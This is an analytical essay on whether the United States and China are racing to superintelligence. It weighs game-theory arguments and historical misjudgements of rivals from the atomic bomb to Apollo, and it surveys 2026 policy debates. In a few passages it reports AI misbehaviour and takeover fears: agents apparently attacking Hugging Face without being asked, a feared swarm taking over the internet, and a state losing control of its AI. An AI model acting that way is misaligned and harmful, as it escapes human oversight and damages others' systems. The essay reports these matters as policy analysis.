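Critics of racing can grant that the prize is enormous and still argue that a race is foolish. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. They argue that, under these assumptions, a racing state has to survive three dangers in a row.

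A state racing for the first-mover prize must first avoid a preventive attack. It could race without that risk only if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, it could keep the project secret, or its rivals thought they could win themselves. The first condition fails if rival governments understand the stakes, and the size of the project makes secrecy unlikely. Rivals that think they can win are presumably close behind, so the state can't count on winning.

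The state must then keep control of what it builds. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat the state that owns it. An advantage becomes decisive only if capabilities jump very quickly, which is also when control is hardest. One reason, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, is that if racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to learn how to make each generation of AI safe before a more capable one replaces it.

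Finally, the state's political system must survive winning the race. Whoever controlled the superintelligence, perhaps one company or a few officials, would have the same decisive advantage over everyone else at home, so a country that raced to defend democracy might lose its own.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. This game has the same structure as the RAND game with a high c. The argument would do little to persuade a government that wants better AI than its rival only for business or defence, since that government never assumed the prize was decisive.

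Advocates of racing can agree that mutual restraint would be best, but they reply, with good reason, that a state that holds back alone gives its rival the prize. That state gets the worst result in the table, which is 0 in this example and 19 in the RAND game with c at 25. In practice, a government must decide how sure it needs to be that its rival will hold back before it does so itself.

The critics' own payoffs imply very different thresholds for how likely a rival must be to hold back before restraint is the better bet. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, the chance has to be above one in nine, or about 11%. In the RAND game with c at 25, it has to be above 64%. In one of the tables that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use to build their case, a state gets 3 if neither side races or if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if only its rival does. A state with those payoffs would have to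 be certain of its rival's restraint to do as well by holding back as by racing, because racing makes no difference if the rival holds back and helps if the rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mean the numbers only as a ranking, but the ranking alone leads to this result.

Their case therefore depends on how much a state's restraint discourages its rival from racing. To illustrate with the same payoffs, suppose the rival holds back 80% of the time if the state does, but only 20% of the time if the state races. Restraint is then worth 2.4 and racing 1.4. If the rival instead holds back 50% of the time when the state does and 40% when it races, restraint is worth 1.5 and racing 1.8. So the dispute is largely about how strongly Beijing would respond to Washington's choices, and Washington to Beijing's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that the threat of sabotage, or benefits from cooperation,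 could strengthen the response.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a rational state builds superintelligence even though it might destroy humanity. The United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of the system if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. If an agreement with inspections cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to 5%, the United States would have reason to hold back. Even an imperfect agreement would be enough if it brought that chance below 10%.

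Company leaders have described their own position similarly. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes a January 2026 exchange in which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

In a model of this problem, a firm that stops can't start again, and each firm suspects that its rival may be the type that never stops. If trust is low, every outcome is a race that ends in disaster. If trust is high, two sensible firms almost always stop. In between, either can happen, and faster detection can at first make matters worse, because a firm that knows it will soon see its rival stop has less reason to stop first, so both may wait. Stopping becomes safe for both only when detection is faster still.

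Much therefore depends on whether each side could see that the other was holding back. Inspections can be a threat because they may show a rival more than whether a country is keeping its promise. Katzke and Futerman are hopeful that restraint on superintelligence could be verified, because a project to build it would need huge data centres, which satellites can spot. They also expect such a project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and to play no part in the economy until it is finished.

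That last expectation looks doubtful in 2026. The companies closest to superintelligence sell their models to millions of customers, and METR found that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic as part of its ordinary product work. Satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show what its chips are computing, so inspectors would probably have to look inside commercial laboratories, which is much more intrusive than counting buildings.

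The argument that pausing hands the prize to a rival is also weaker for a leader than for a country that is level or behind. In one strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the leading firm pauses when it gets too far ahead of safety research and resumes when either the research or its rival catches up. Based on the 93-day lead measured in early December, American companies could stop for about three months before the best downloadable Chinese model caught up, and perhaps for longer if Chinese developers depend on copying them. They would lose their lead, but China would not yet have won. A longer pause would need China to slow down too.

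## What happened in earlier races when a rival was misjudged?

Before a government can decide whether to slow down, it has to estimate how far behind its rival is. The United States made four such estimates between 1939 and 1969. It badly overestimated Germany's progress towards an atomic bomb and the Soviet Union's missile force, and badly underestimated Soviet progress towards an atomic bomb. Its analysts judged the Soviet Moon programme fairly well, but by then the United States had already committed itself to a race.

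### The German bomb

Two German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that fission might lead to extremely powerful bombs, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. Many scientists who later joined the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build a bomb, had fled Hitler. They knew how good German physicists were and feared that Germany was ahead.

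In fact, Germany had hardly started work on a bomb. In 1942, the year the US Army took charge of the Manhattan Project, the German army decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and handed the research back to civilians. In November 1944, an Allied intelligence team found a leading physicist's papers in Strasbourg and learned how little the Germans had achieved.

By then the United States had spent most of the project's roughly $2 billion, and it carried on. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned that Germany had given up on building a bomb, but hardly anyone followed him. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test, and the United States used the bomb against Japan that August. Fear of Germany had started the work, but the war with Japan and the money already spent were enough to keep it going.

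The fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first probably brought the bomb forward by years. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, points out that scientists saw in 1939 that fission might power both bombs and reactors. The first bomb took little more than five years, but the first nuclear power station did not open until 1951. The comparison is rough because a power station, unlike a bomb, has to compete with coal.

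### The Soviet bomb

After the war, American officials made the opposite mistake and underestimated their rival. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reports that Leslie Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project, expected a Soviet bomb to take 20 years, and that President Truman thought the Soviet Union would never build one.

US intelligence analysts expected the first Soviet atomic bomb later than it came. In October 1946 their estimate was between 1950 and 1953. In the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), the agency's director told Truman that the most probable date was mid-1953 and that mid-1950 was the earliest remotely possible one. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, just over a year after the 1948 estimate and nearly four years before its most probable date.

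Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, attributes much of the error to a mistaken assumption about Soviet uranium supplies. The United States and Britain controlled nearly all the known high-grade ore, and analysts inferred from pre-war geological surveys that the Soviet Union had little of its own. In January 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that it was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month. The United States made only three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure could be used to extract uranium metal from ore, and the shipments were enough to produce as much as 60 tons of uranium a month. The Soviet Union was already mining poorer ore in the Urals, but the analysts decided that its reserves could not support a programme of that size, so they did not change their forecast dates for the first Soviet bomb.

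The analysts also used the American project as a timetable for the Soviet one. But the Soviet Union knew from the start that a bomb would work, and it had help from captured German scientists and from spies inside the Manhattan Project. Burr (2009) estimates that the spying saved a year or two. Steury writes that the analysts' forecasts became more precise but less accurate as they did more work. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test, a CIA office issued a paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. An American aircraft had already collected radioactive debris from the explosion.

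While US officials believed a Soviet bomb was years away, they had little reason to hurry. Stalin kept the first Soviet atomic test secret because he didn't want to speed up American weapons work, but Truman announced it on 23 September 1949. According to Burr, the news helped prompt NSC 68, a policy paper of April 1950 that called for massive military spending. After the test, the US Air Force overestimated what the Soviet Union could do. In October 1949 it estimated that Soviet bombers could already deliver atomic weapons to the north-western United States. At the end of 1951 the Soviet Union still had only a handful of weapons it could deliver anywhere.

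### What did the atomic monopoly bring?

The United States was the only country with the bomb for 49 months, from its first test to the first Soviet one. This is the closest historical parallel to winning a race for a decisive weapon, and it did not let the United States dictate to its rival. During those years communists seized power in Czechoslovakia and Stalin blockaded West Berlin. The monopoly may still have restrained Stalin to some degree. Burr writes that having a Soviet bomb emboldened him to support North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950, which suggests that he had been more cautious without it.

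The American lead shrank from four years to three. The United States tested a full hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union followed in November 1955.

At least two facts could explain why the monopoly brought the United States so little, and they have different implications for AI. One is that the United States had few bombs at first, which might not apply to AI because a developer can run as many copies of a finished system as its chips allow. The other is that American leaders chose not to exploit their position. Ferguson calls their self-restraint striking and sees far less of it in the Trump administration. If restraint was the main reason, a more ruthless government might have gained much more from the same lead.

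People who expect AI to be different also argue that AI, unlike a bomb, could help design a better version of itself. If AI made research four times faster for the leader alone, a 49-month lead would amount to more than 16 years of progress at the ordinary pace. AI might also bring power through hacking or economic growth, whereas Truman could use his weapon only by destroying cities.

AI may be easier to copy than the atomic bomb was. Soviet spies stole bomb designs, but the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and factories to make a bomb, whereas a stolen AI model is already finished. The American lead in AI, measured at 93 days in early December, is about a sixteenth as long as the American atomic monopoly.

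Ferguson compares today's American lead in AI to the early American nuclear monopoly mainly because of how the AI lead might look from Beijing. If Chinese leaders expect a crippling cyberattack while they are behind, he argues, they may act first, most obviously by taking control of the Taiwan Strait and the island's chip factories. Stalin responded to the nuclear monopoly by building his own bomb rather than attacking, but this is only partly reassuring because he had no good way to attack the American programme.

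### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental missile, and within weeks it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that his country was mass-producing such missiles. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union was opening a dangerous "missile gap".

The table compares the forecasts that US intelligence agencies approved in February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviet Union actually had. The figures come from an internal CIA history, Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*.

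| Date | Actual launchers | Main forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The main forecast for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high, and the Soviet Union did not reach that number until after mid-1963.

American analysts overestimated the Soviet missile force partly because they confused what the Soviet Union could build with what it would build, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. The first Soviet long-range missile was huge, and crews couldn't keep it fuelled for long. Around 1958 Soviet leaders apparently decided to deploy only a few and wait for a better design. American analysts took the continued tests as a sign that a large force was coming.

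Analysts did notice some evidence against the forecasts of a large Soviet missile force. A panel of experts had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet missile tests by July 1959, but by August there had been only 15. The panel concluded that the programme was "deliberate" and not a crash effort, but it still thought the Soviet Union might have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962. In 1960 analysts checked about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the known test range. One of them calculated that building a force as large as the forecasts implied would need up to 500,000 construction workers, a workforce that would have been hard to overlook. The Air Force nevertheless concluded that the search was missing the evidence.

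The Air Force stood to gain a larger missile budget if people believed in a missile gap, and Democrats could use the gap against a Republican administration. Rendall and colleagues see a similar pattern in technology companies' lobbying over an AI race. Khrushchev also had a reason to exaggerate Soviet missile strength. He told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power.

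John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. He had received the government's figures, and Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, rejects the popular story that officials withheld them. Within days of taking office, Kennedy ordered the military to speed up its entire missile programme. The U.S. Naval Institute (1961) reports that the Polaris submarine missile programme was to be brought forward by nine to ten months.

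The missile gap disappeared from American estimates in 1961. American satellites had begun photographing the Soviet Union in August 1960, and in spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, told his handlers that the gap was a hoax. In September, analysts cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) gives their new forecast for mid-1963 as 75 to 125. The Air Force dissented and predicted about 250, but the actual number was 91.

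American missile production didn't return to its earlier level. In *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13*, Taylor wrote that Defence Secretary Robert McNamara wanted to order 100 more Minuteman missiles, while the Air Force wanted 600. Production would grow more slowly than planned, but another 600 Minutemen were already on order, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000.

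The United States had been ahead all along. Its first intercontinental missile had become operational in September 1959, four months before the first Soviet one, and the country had never had fewer than its rival. The lead did little to make Americans safer, partly because they didn't know they had it. The lead may also have provoked the Soviet Union. Many historians think Khrushchev put medium-range missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for his shortage of long-range ones.

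### The race to the Moon

The American fear of being behind in space was better founded. The Soviet Union had put the first satellite into orbit and, in April 1961, the first person. Six weeks later Kennedy promised to land an American on the Moon before the end of the decade.

The Soviet Union did not formally commit to a Moon landing until August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's promise. In April 1963 the CIA could not be certain that the Soviets were racing to the Moon, but put the chances at better than even, according to The Black Vault's *Soviet Intentions Concerning Manned Lunar Landing, 25 April 1963*. By mid-1964 the United States had spent about $16 billion on space. The Black Vault's *Comparison of US and Estimated Soviet Expenditures For Space Programs, August 1964* puts the Soviet total at $6 billion to $10 billion. The United States thought it was behind while spending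 far more than the Soviet Union, and its effort probably helped persuade the Soviets to compete.

NASA reported to Congress in 1973 that Apollo had cost $25.4 billion, according to Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo*. The Planetary Society calculates that the program cost $264 billion in 2019 dollars, or $288 billion with the earlier Gemini flights and robotic probes. Spread over 1961 to 1972, the larger figure comes to $24 billion a year, more than NASA's whole budget in 2019.

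Apollo spending peaked in 1966, three years before the landing, according to CBS News' *Apollo 11*. Some decline was natural once engineers had designed the rockets and spacecraft, but fear of losing may also have faded. CIA analysts judged in 1965 that the Soviet Union was not competitive. The Space Review finds that they were surprisingly accurate about the Soviet schedule and told both the White House and NASA. The giant Soviet Moon rocket failed on all four of its test flights.

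Artemis, NASA's current Moon programme, is less urgent than Apollo was and offers a rough comparison. Apollo cost about $290 billion in 2025 dollars up to its first landing, and Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, expects Artemis to cost roughly $105 billion. Apollo landed a crew eight years after Kennedy's promise, and Artemis, counting from 2017, will take longer despite sixty years of advances in technology. Artemis also has different aims and a lower tolerance for danger. In January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed three Apollo astronauts, and no Apollo crew flew for another 20 months.

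The United States gained enormous prestige by landing people on the Moon first, but no power to stop the Soviet Union from using space. The last Apollo crew left the Moon in 1972.

### Does fear speed projects up?

Polaris is the best evidence that fear of a rival speeds up a programme, because it had a schedule before Kennedy changed it. Nobody knows when the United States would have built a bomb or landed on the Moon without a rival, though both would almost certainly have taken longer. In all three cases, the government could speed up the work with more money, factories and labour. A national AI project could do the same only if a shortage of these was holding AI back.

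The effect on total military spending is less clear. Wohlstetter (1974), a nuclear strategist, disputed the theory that overestimates of Soviet forces drove the arms race. American spending on strategic weapons stayed high from 1956 to 1961 and then fell. It had reached that level a year before Sputnik, so fear of a missile gap can't explain it, although that fear did change how quickly particular weapons arrived.

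Wohlstetter also found that after the missile gap the United States underestimated how many missiles and bombers the Soviet Union would deploy, and did so for much longer than the gap had lasted. Since the United States both overestimated and underestimated the same rival, a forecaster can't correct for such errors by always assuming that China is closer to AGI than it looks, or always assuming that it is further away. Official statements are also unreliable, since Stalin concealed the Soviet bomb and Khrushchev boasted of missiles that didn't exist.

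The forecast of September 1961 was accurate because analysts had better evidence, from satellite photographs and a well-placed spy. Satellites can't show how capable China's unreleased models are, so on that question AI analysts are in a position more like that of analysts in 1948 than in 1961.

### When states declined to race

Four famous cases can't show how often governments misjudge their rivals, especially when three are famous partly because of the misjudgement. All four also concern American views of a wartime or Cold War enemy, and a list of races leaves out the ones that never started.

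Some of the supposed rivals in these cases had chosen not to race. Germany gave up in 1942 on building an atomic bomb during the war. The Soviet Union chose not to mass-produce its first long-range missile and ignored Kennedy's challenge to race to the Moon for three years. Each time, the United States either didn't know or wasn't sure, so its rival's restraint didn't slow it down.

The United States has declined races too. In 1971 Congress stopped paying for a supersonic airliner, although Britain and France were already flying Concorde and the Soviet Union was flying its own. Concorde never earned back what it cost to develop, so the United States lost little by staying out.

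President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Western governments did not learn its scale until one of its leading scientists defected in 1989.

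## Do the United States and China believe they are racing to superintelligence?

American officials of both parties have said for years that the United States is racing China in AI. Far fewer have said that the race is to superintelligence, and in its published plans the Chinese government treats AI mainly as a tool for industry. A government that wants the world to buy its chips and software will make different choices from one that expects the winner to rule the loser, so a forecaster needs to know which race each side thinks it is in.

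### How the idea reached Washington

In 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer identifies that plan as the source of American fears of losing an AI race. The same year, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

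In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States was not ready to compete with China. It called for a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. The commission was warning about China's progress in AI generally, and the focus on AGI came later. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how American concern shifted in 2021 and 2022 from the misuse of advanced AI by anyone to the danger that China would reach AGI first. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips.

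OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month. Three ideas then became popular among American policymakers, according to Transformer: AGI was near, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would dominate for good. Axios reported in January 2025 that every background conversation with President Biden's senior officials came back to China. Much of the evidence that these officials believed in a race to AGI comes from journalists' accounts of private conversations. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 call for a Manhattan Project to acquire AGI is firmer evidence because the commission made it in public.

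### What does the Trump administration want to win?

The White House's AI Action Plan, released in July 2025, opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the plan's reason, which is that the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. An ecosystem here consists of companies, chips, software and customers, so the prize looks more like market share than sole possession of a superintelligence.

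Some of President Trump's advisers have rejected the idea of a race to AGI. Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then the White House "AI czar", said winning meant having the world run on American technology instead of Chinese.

The two ideas of winning lead to opposite policies on chips. If the first country to reach AGI will dominate the rest, selling Nvidia's best chips to China helps a rival get there. If winning means everyone uses American technology, the same sale is a small gain for the United States, and Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to build its own.

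Other members of the administration sound closer to the first view. Vice President Vance has worried that Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI if the United States paused AI development for safety. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the armed forces to build AI into various systems and wrote that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than imperfectly aligned AI. This is an unusually open example of an official accepting less care because he believes there is a race. Democrats use similar language. Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, has warned that a country that falls behind China on AI will fall behind everywhere.

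In September 2026, several leaders of AI companies called for slower development. According to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Trump played down the idea and said that the United States was ahead of China. He added that "whoever wins AI, wins", a slogan that does not specify what winning would consist of.

Trump's vocabulary makes official statements harder to interpret. He dislikes the term AI and has replaced it with "super intelligence", so White House documents from autumn 2026 use that phrase for AI of every kind, including chatbots. Its repeated use there is not evidence that anyone in the White House expects machines that far surpass the best human minds.

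### Who gained from the idea?

Transformer's investigation draws on a forthcoming paper that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell. They traced how technology companies used the race with China to argue for policies they wanted anyway.

American technology companies and investors have used the idea of a race with China to argue against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website telling Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. In its comments on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentions China more than 30 times to support requests that include looser copyright rules for training data.

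Palantir and Scale AI also cited China when they pushed for more Pentagon funding for AI. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. During this period, Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay urged the United States to build far more data centres and power stations to beat China, started a hedge fund that invests in chips, data centres and energy companies. It reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

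Some of the people who profited may have believed everything they said. The companies' interests also conflict, and each describes the race in a way that suits its business. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China and argues that America wins by sharing its technology, while Anthropic wants tighter export controls, which would hold back its Chinese competitors.

Critics of the race have connections too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funded work at RAND and at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank. Transformer lists both organizations among the groups that appear to have shaped Biden's policy on China.

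Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea of a race to decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". The investigation has good evidence about who spread the idea and what they stood to gain from it, but whether it is a fiction depends on what China is doing.

### The case for staying ahead

One of the fullest recent arguments for an American lead comes from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and wants to slow AI down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for going more slowly. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. His other reason was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the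 entire internet.

Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He thought that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well.

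But Amodei also set a limit on how far democracies could slow down, which *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) examines in detail. He argues that they can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, because otherwise China would pull ahead. Those projects would then risk losing control of their AI, a risk he says American companies are working to prevent. If they kept control, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

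A slowdown limited in this way could be very short. A lead of about three months in early December would give researchers far less time than the year or two Amodei hopes for.

*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on the remote use of data centres abroad. Anthropic's May estimate of a possible 12-to-24-month US lead depended partly on such controls. The export controls and the slowdown therefore form a single plan in which the United States widens its lead and then uses the extra time for safety work. The plan fails if the controls don't widen the lead, or if the extra time goes into better products instead.

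Proponents also argue that a lead would help diplomacy. In a post describing two possible versions of 2028, Anthropic argues that if America keeps its advantage in compute, democracies will set the rules for AI and safety talks with China will be most likely to succeed. Presumably, a country that is clearly behind has more to gain from an agreement. Tarun Chhabra, who advised the Biden White House on technology, made a broader case to the Senate. He recommended as large a lead as possible because AI could transform science and manufacturing within years instead of decades (Chhabra, 2025).

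Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, as Transformer summarises it, proposed that allied democracies build AI quickly while denying their rivals chips. The democracies would then use their lead to give authoritarian countries a choice between becoming liberal democracies, in return for a share of AI's economic benefits, and facing a superior military. Chinese leaders who read this would have reason to think that an American victory could end Communist Party rule.

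In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) repeated that a pause was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. Amodei still wanted to work with China on safety while keeping the export controls. Some supporters of racing think he concedes too much. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) sided with Trump against him.

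### What do the critics answer?

Bauschard agrees that the United States can't stop developing AI while China continues, but thinks Amodei leaves out most of the steps between a better model and military domination, such as building drone factories. A country could also lead in one kind of AI and trail in another. If China had AI in more factories while an American model solved harder mathematics problems, it would be hard to say which country "has the lead".

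Bauschard also sees a contradiction in the essay, because Amodei warns that AI could escape human control but then treats China's AI as an obedient weapon. This is only partly fair, since Amodei considers both the possibility that China loses control of its AI and the possibility that it doesn't. The objection is stronger against the American side of the plan, because a large American lead helps only if the United States can control what it builds.

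Anthropic has written that a government with a new AI capability could put it into military use "in weeks, not years". Jeffrey Ding, who studies how technologies spread, disputes this in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, arguing that more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies took far longer to spread through economies and armed forces. His evidence is weaker for hacking and for software updates to drones that an army already owns.

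Another critique, *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, argues that being authoritarian describes how a state treats its own people and doesn't make it dangerous to other countries. Amodei himself writes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their government's AI. A supporter of his could answer that a government's intentions may change once it gains the advantage, though that is also true of the United States.

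Arbel and Tokson argue that going faster can help a rival catch up. OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024 and said little about how it was built. But the release showed competitors that the approach worked, so they knew where to put their effort, and DeepSeek published a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leaders in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines stayed ahead for decades because the know-how lay in factories and was hard to copy. Their examples therefore suggest that controls on chipmaking equipment could protect a lead for much longer than faster work on models could.

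They add that the only lasting way to win a military race would be to conquer the rival or permanently destroy its ability to do AI research. They argue that officials who want that should say so instead of talking about a finish line.

Other critics focus on Amodei's motives, which have no bearing on whether China could use a lead to dominate other countries. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed a limit on speed. Chinese state media made a similar charge, and People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) dismissed his claims about China as groundless.

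### What do Chinese plans and companies aim for?

China's most comprehensive plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. The plan is meant to spread AI through one industry after another, and its most urgent goals are to boost the economy and cope with an ageing, shrinking population. The National Development and Reform Commission, the government's economic planning agency, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

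China's Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions AGI only in a promise to "explore development paths" for it. Even this may sound more ambitious in translation than it is. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool with many uses more than a machine that equals people at everything.

Chinese companies are more ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, but their companies have much less money for it than their American competitors. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

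Chinese researchers also disagree about how to reach AGI. Most American laboratories expect it to come from training language models with more and more compute. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts this and believes that true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. So does Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. If they are right, the size of China's largest training runs is a poor measure of its progress toward AGI.

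China's low spending on AGI is weaker evidence of what it wants than it would be if the country had plenty of chips. China may be putting its chips into factories and hospitals because it has no better option, rather than because it prefers to. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that Chinese laboratories have fewer chips and less capital, so it wouldn't make sense for them to bet everything on more compute. That reason would no longer apply if the shortage ended.

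Chinese officials have also begun to speak more openly about the dangers of AI. In November 2026, the planning agency said that China would speed up its AI legislation and write safety standards for every stage of an AI system's life, as the news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The same month, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that leading models already show signs of slipping out of human control, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten humanity's survival.

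The party's own journal would be unlikely to print an idea that its leaders considered absurd, so the essay makes it harder to argue that Beijing hasn't thought about superintelligence. But the essay isn't policy, and it doesn't show what Beijing will do. A government that takes an intelligence explosion seriously could decide to prevent one or to achieve one first.

### Could Beijing be racing in secret?

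The usual reading of this evidence is that the Chinese government is not racing to superintelligence. Its plans focus on industry, its spending is modest, and it has made no concerted move to centralize control of the country's compute. Transformer describes such control as necessary for any serious large-scale state effort to build AGI.

China may instead be racing in secret. The Soviet Union concealed its first atomic test and its biological weapons programme, so a secret Chinese AI project would be unlikely to appear in a Five-Year Plan.

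China's use of its chips is much better evidence of whether it is racing secretly than its published plans are, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20% suspicion that Beijing is racing secretly. If it were, its public plans would probably still be about factories, say 80% of the time. If it weren't, they would always be about factories. Reading plans about factories should therefore lower the analyst's suspicion only to about 17% (0.16 ÷ 0.96). Central control of compute is harder to hide. If a secret race had only a 30% chance of leaving no sign of such control, finding no sign would cut the original 20% to about 7% (0.06 ÷ 0.86).

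The chip shortage also makes a large secret Chinese project less likely, because Chinese companies need their chips to train and run the models they keep releasing. Smuggled and rented chips could still support a smaller project, which nobody outside China can rule out.

Distillation is weaker evidence about whether China believes it is racing to superintelligence. In September 2026 the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models. China's commerce ministry called this groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation. The accusation, if true, shows that Chinese companies want to match the best American models, which they would want for commercial reasons anyway.

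A third possibility is that Beijing isn't racing now but will start. Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the Communist Party would come to recognize the importance of AGI, and *AI 2027* includes a Chinese national push. American statements could help bring one about. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House published the AI Action Plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant at the conference said the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China who argue for safety rules.

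Chinese specialists read what American company leaders write. Fudan University has published a summary of a June 2026 essay by Amodei, including his proposal for a coalition of American allies that would tighten chip controls and secure democratic leadership in AI.

Export controls may also produce a different kind of race. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that each country wants to make sure the other can't cut off its access to technology. That alone gives China reason to hurry to make its own advanced chips, even if no Chinese leader believes in superintelligence. An American analyst could easily think China was preparing to race to AGI, and the new chips would make such a race possible later.

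### The talks of 2026

The United States and China spent much of 2026 arranging talks about AI, and at a May summit in Beijing they agreed to a new round on AI safety. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials valued such talks partly for what they could reveal about China's progress and weaknesses.

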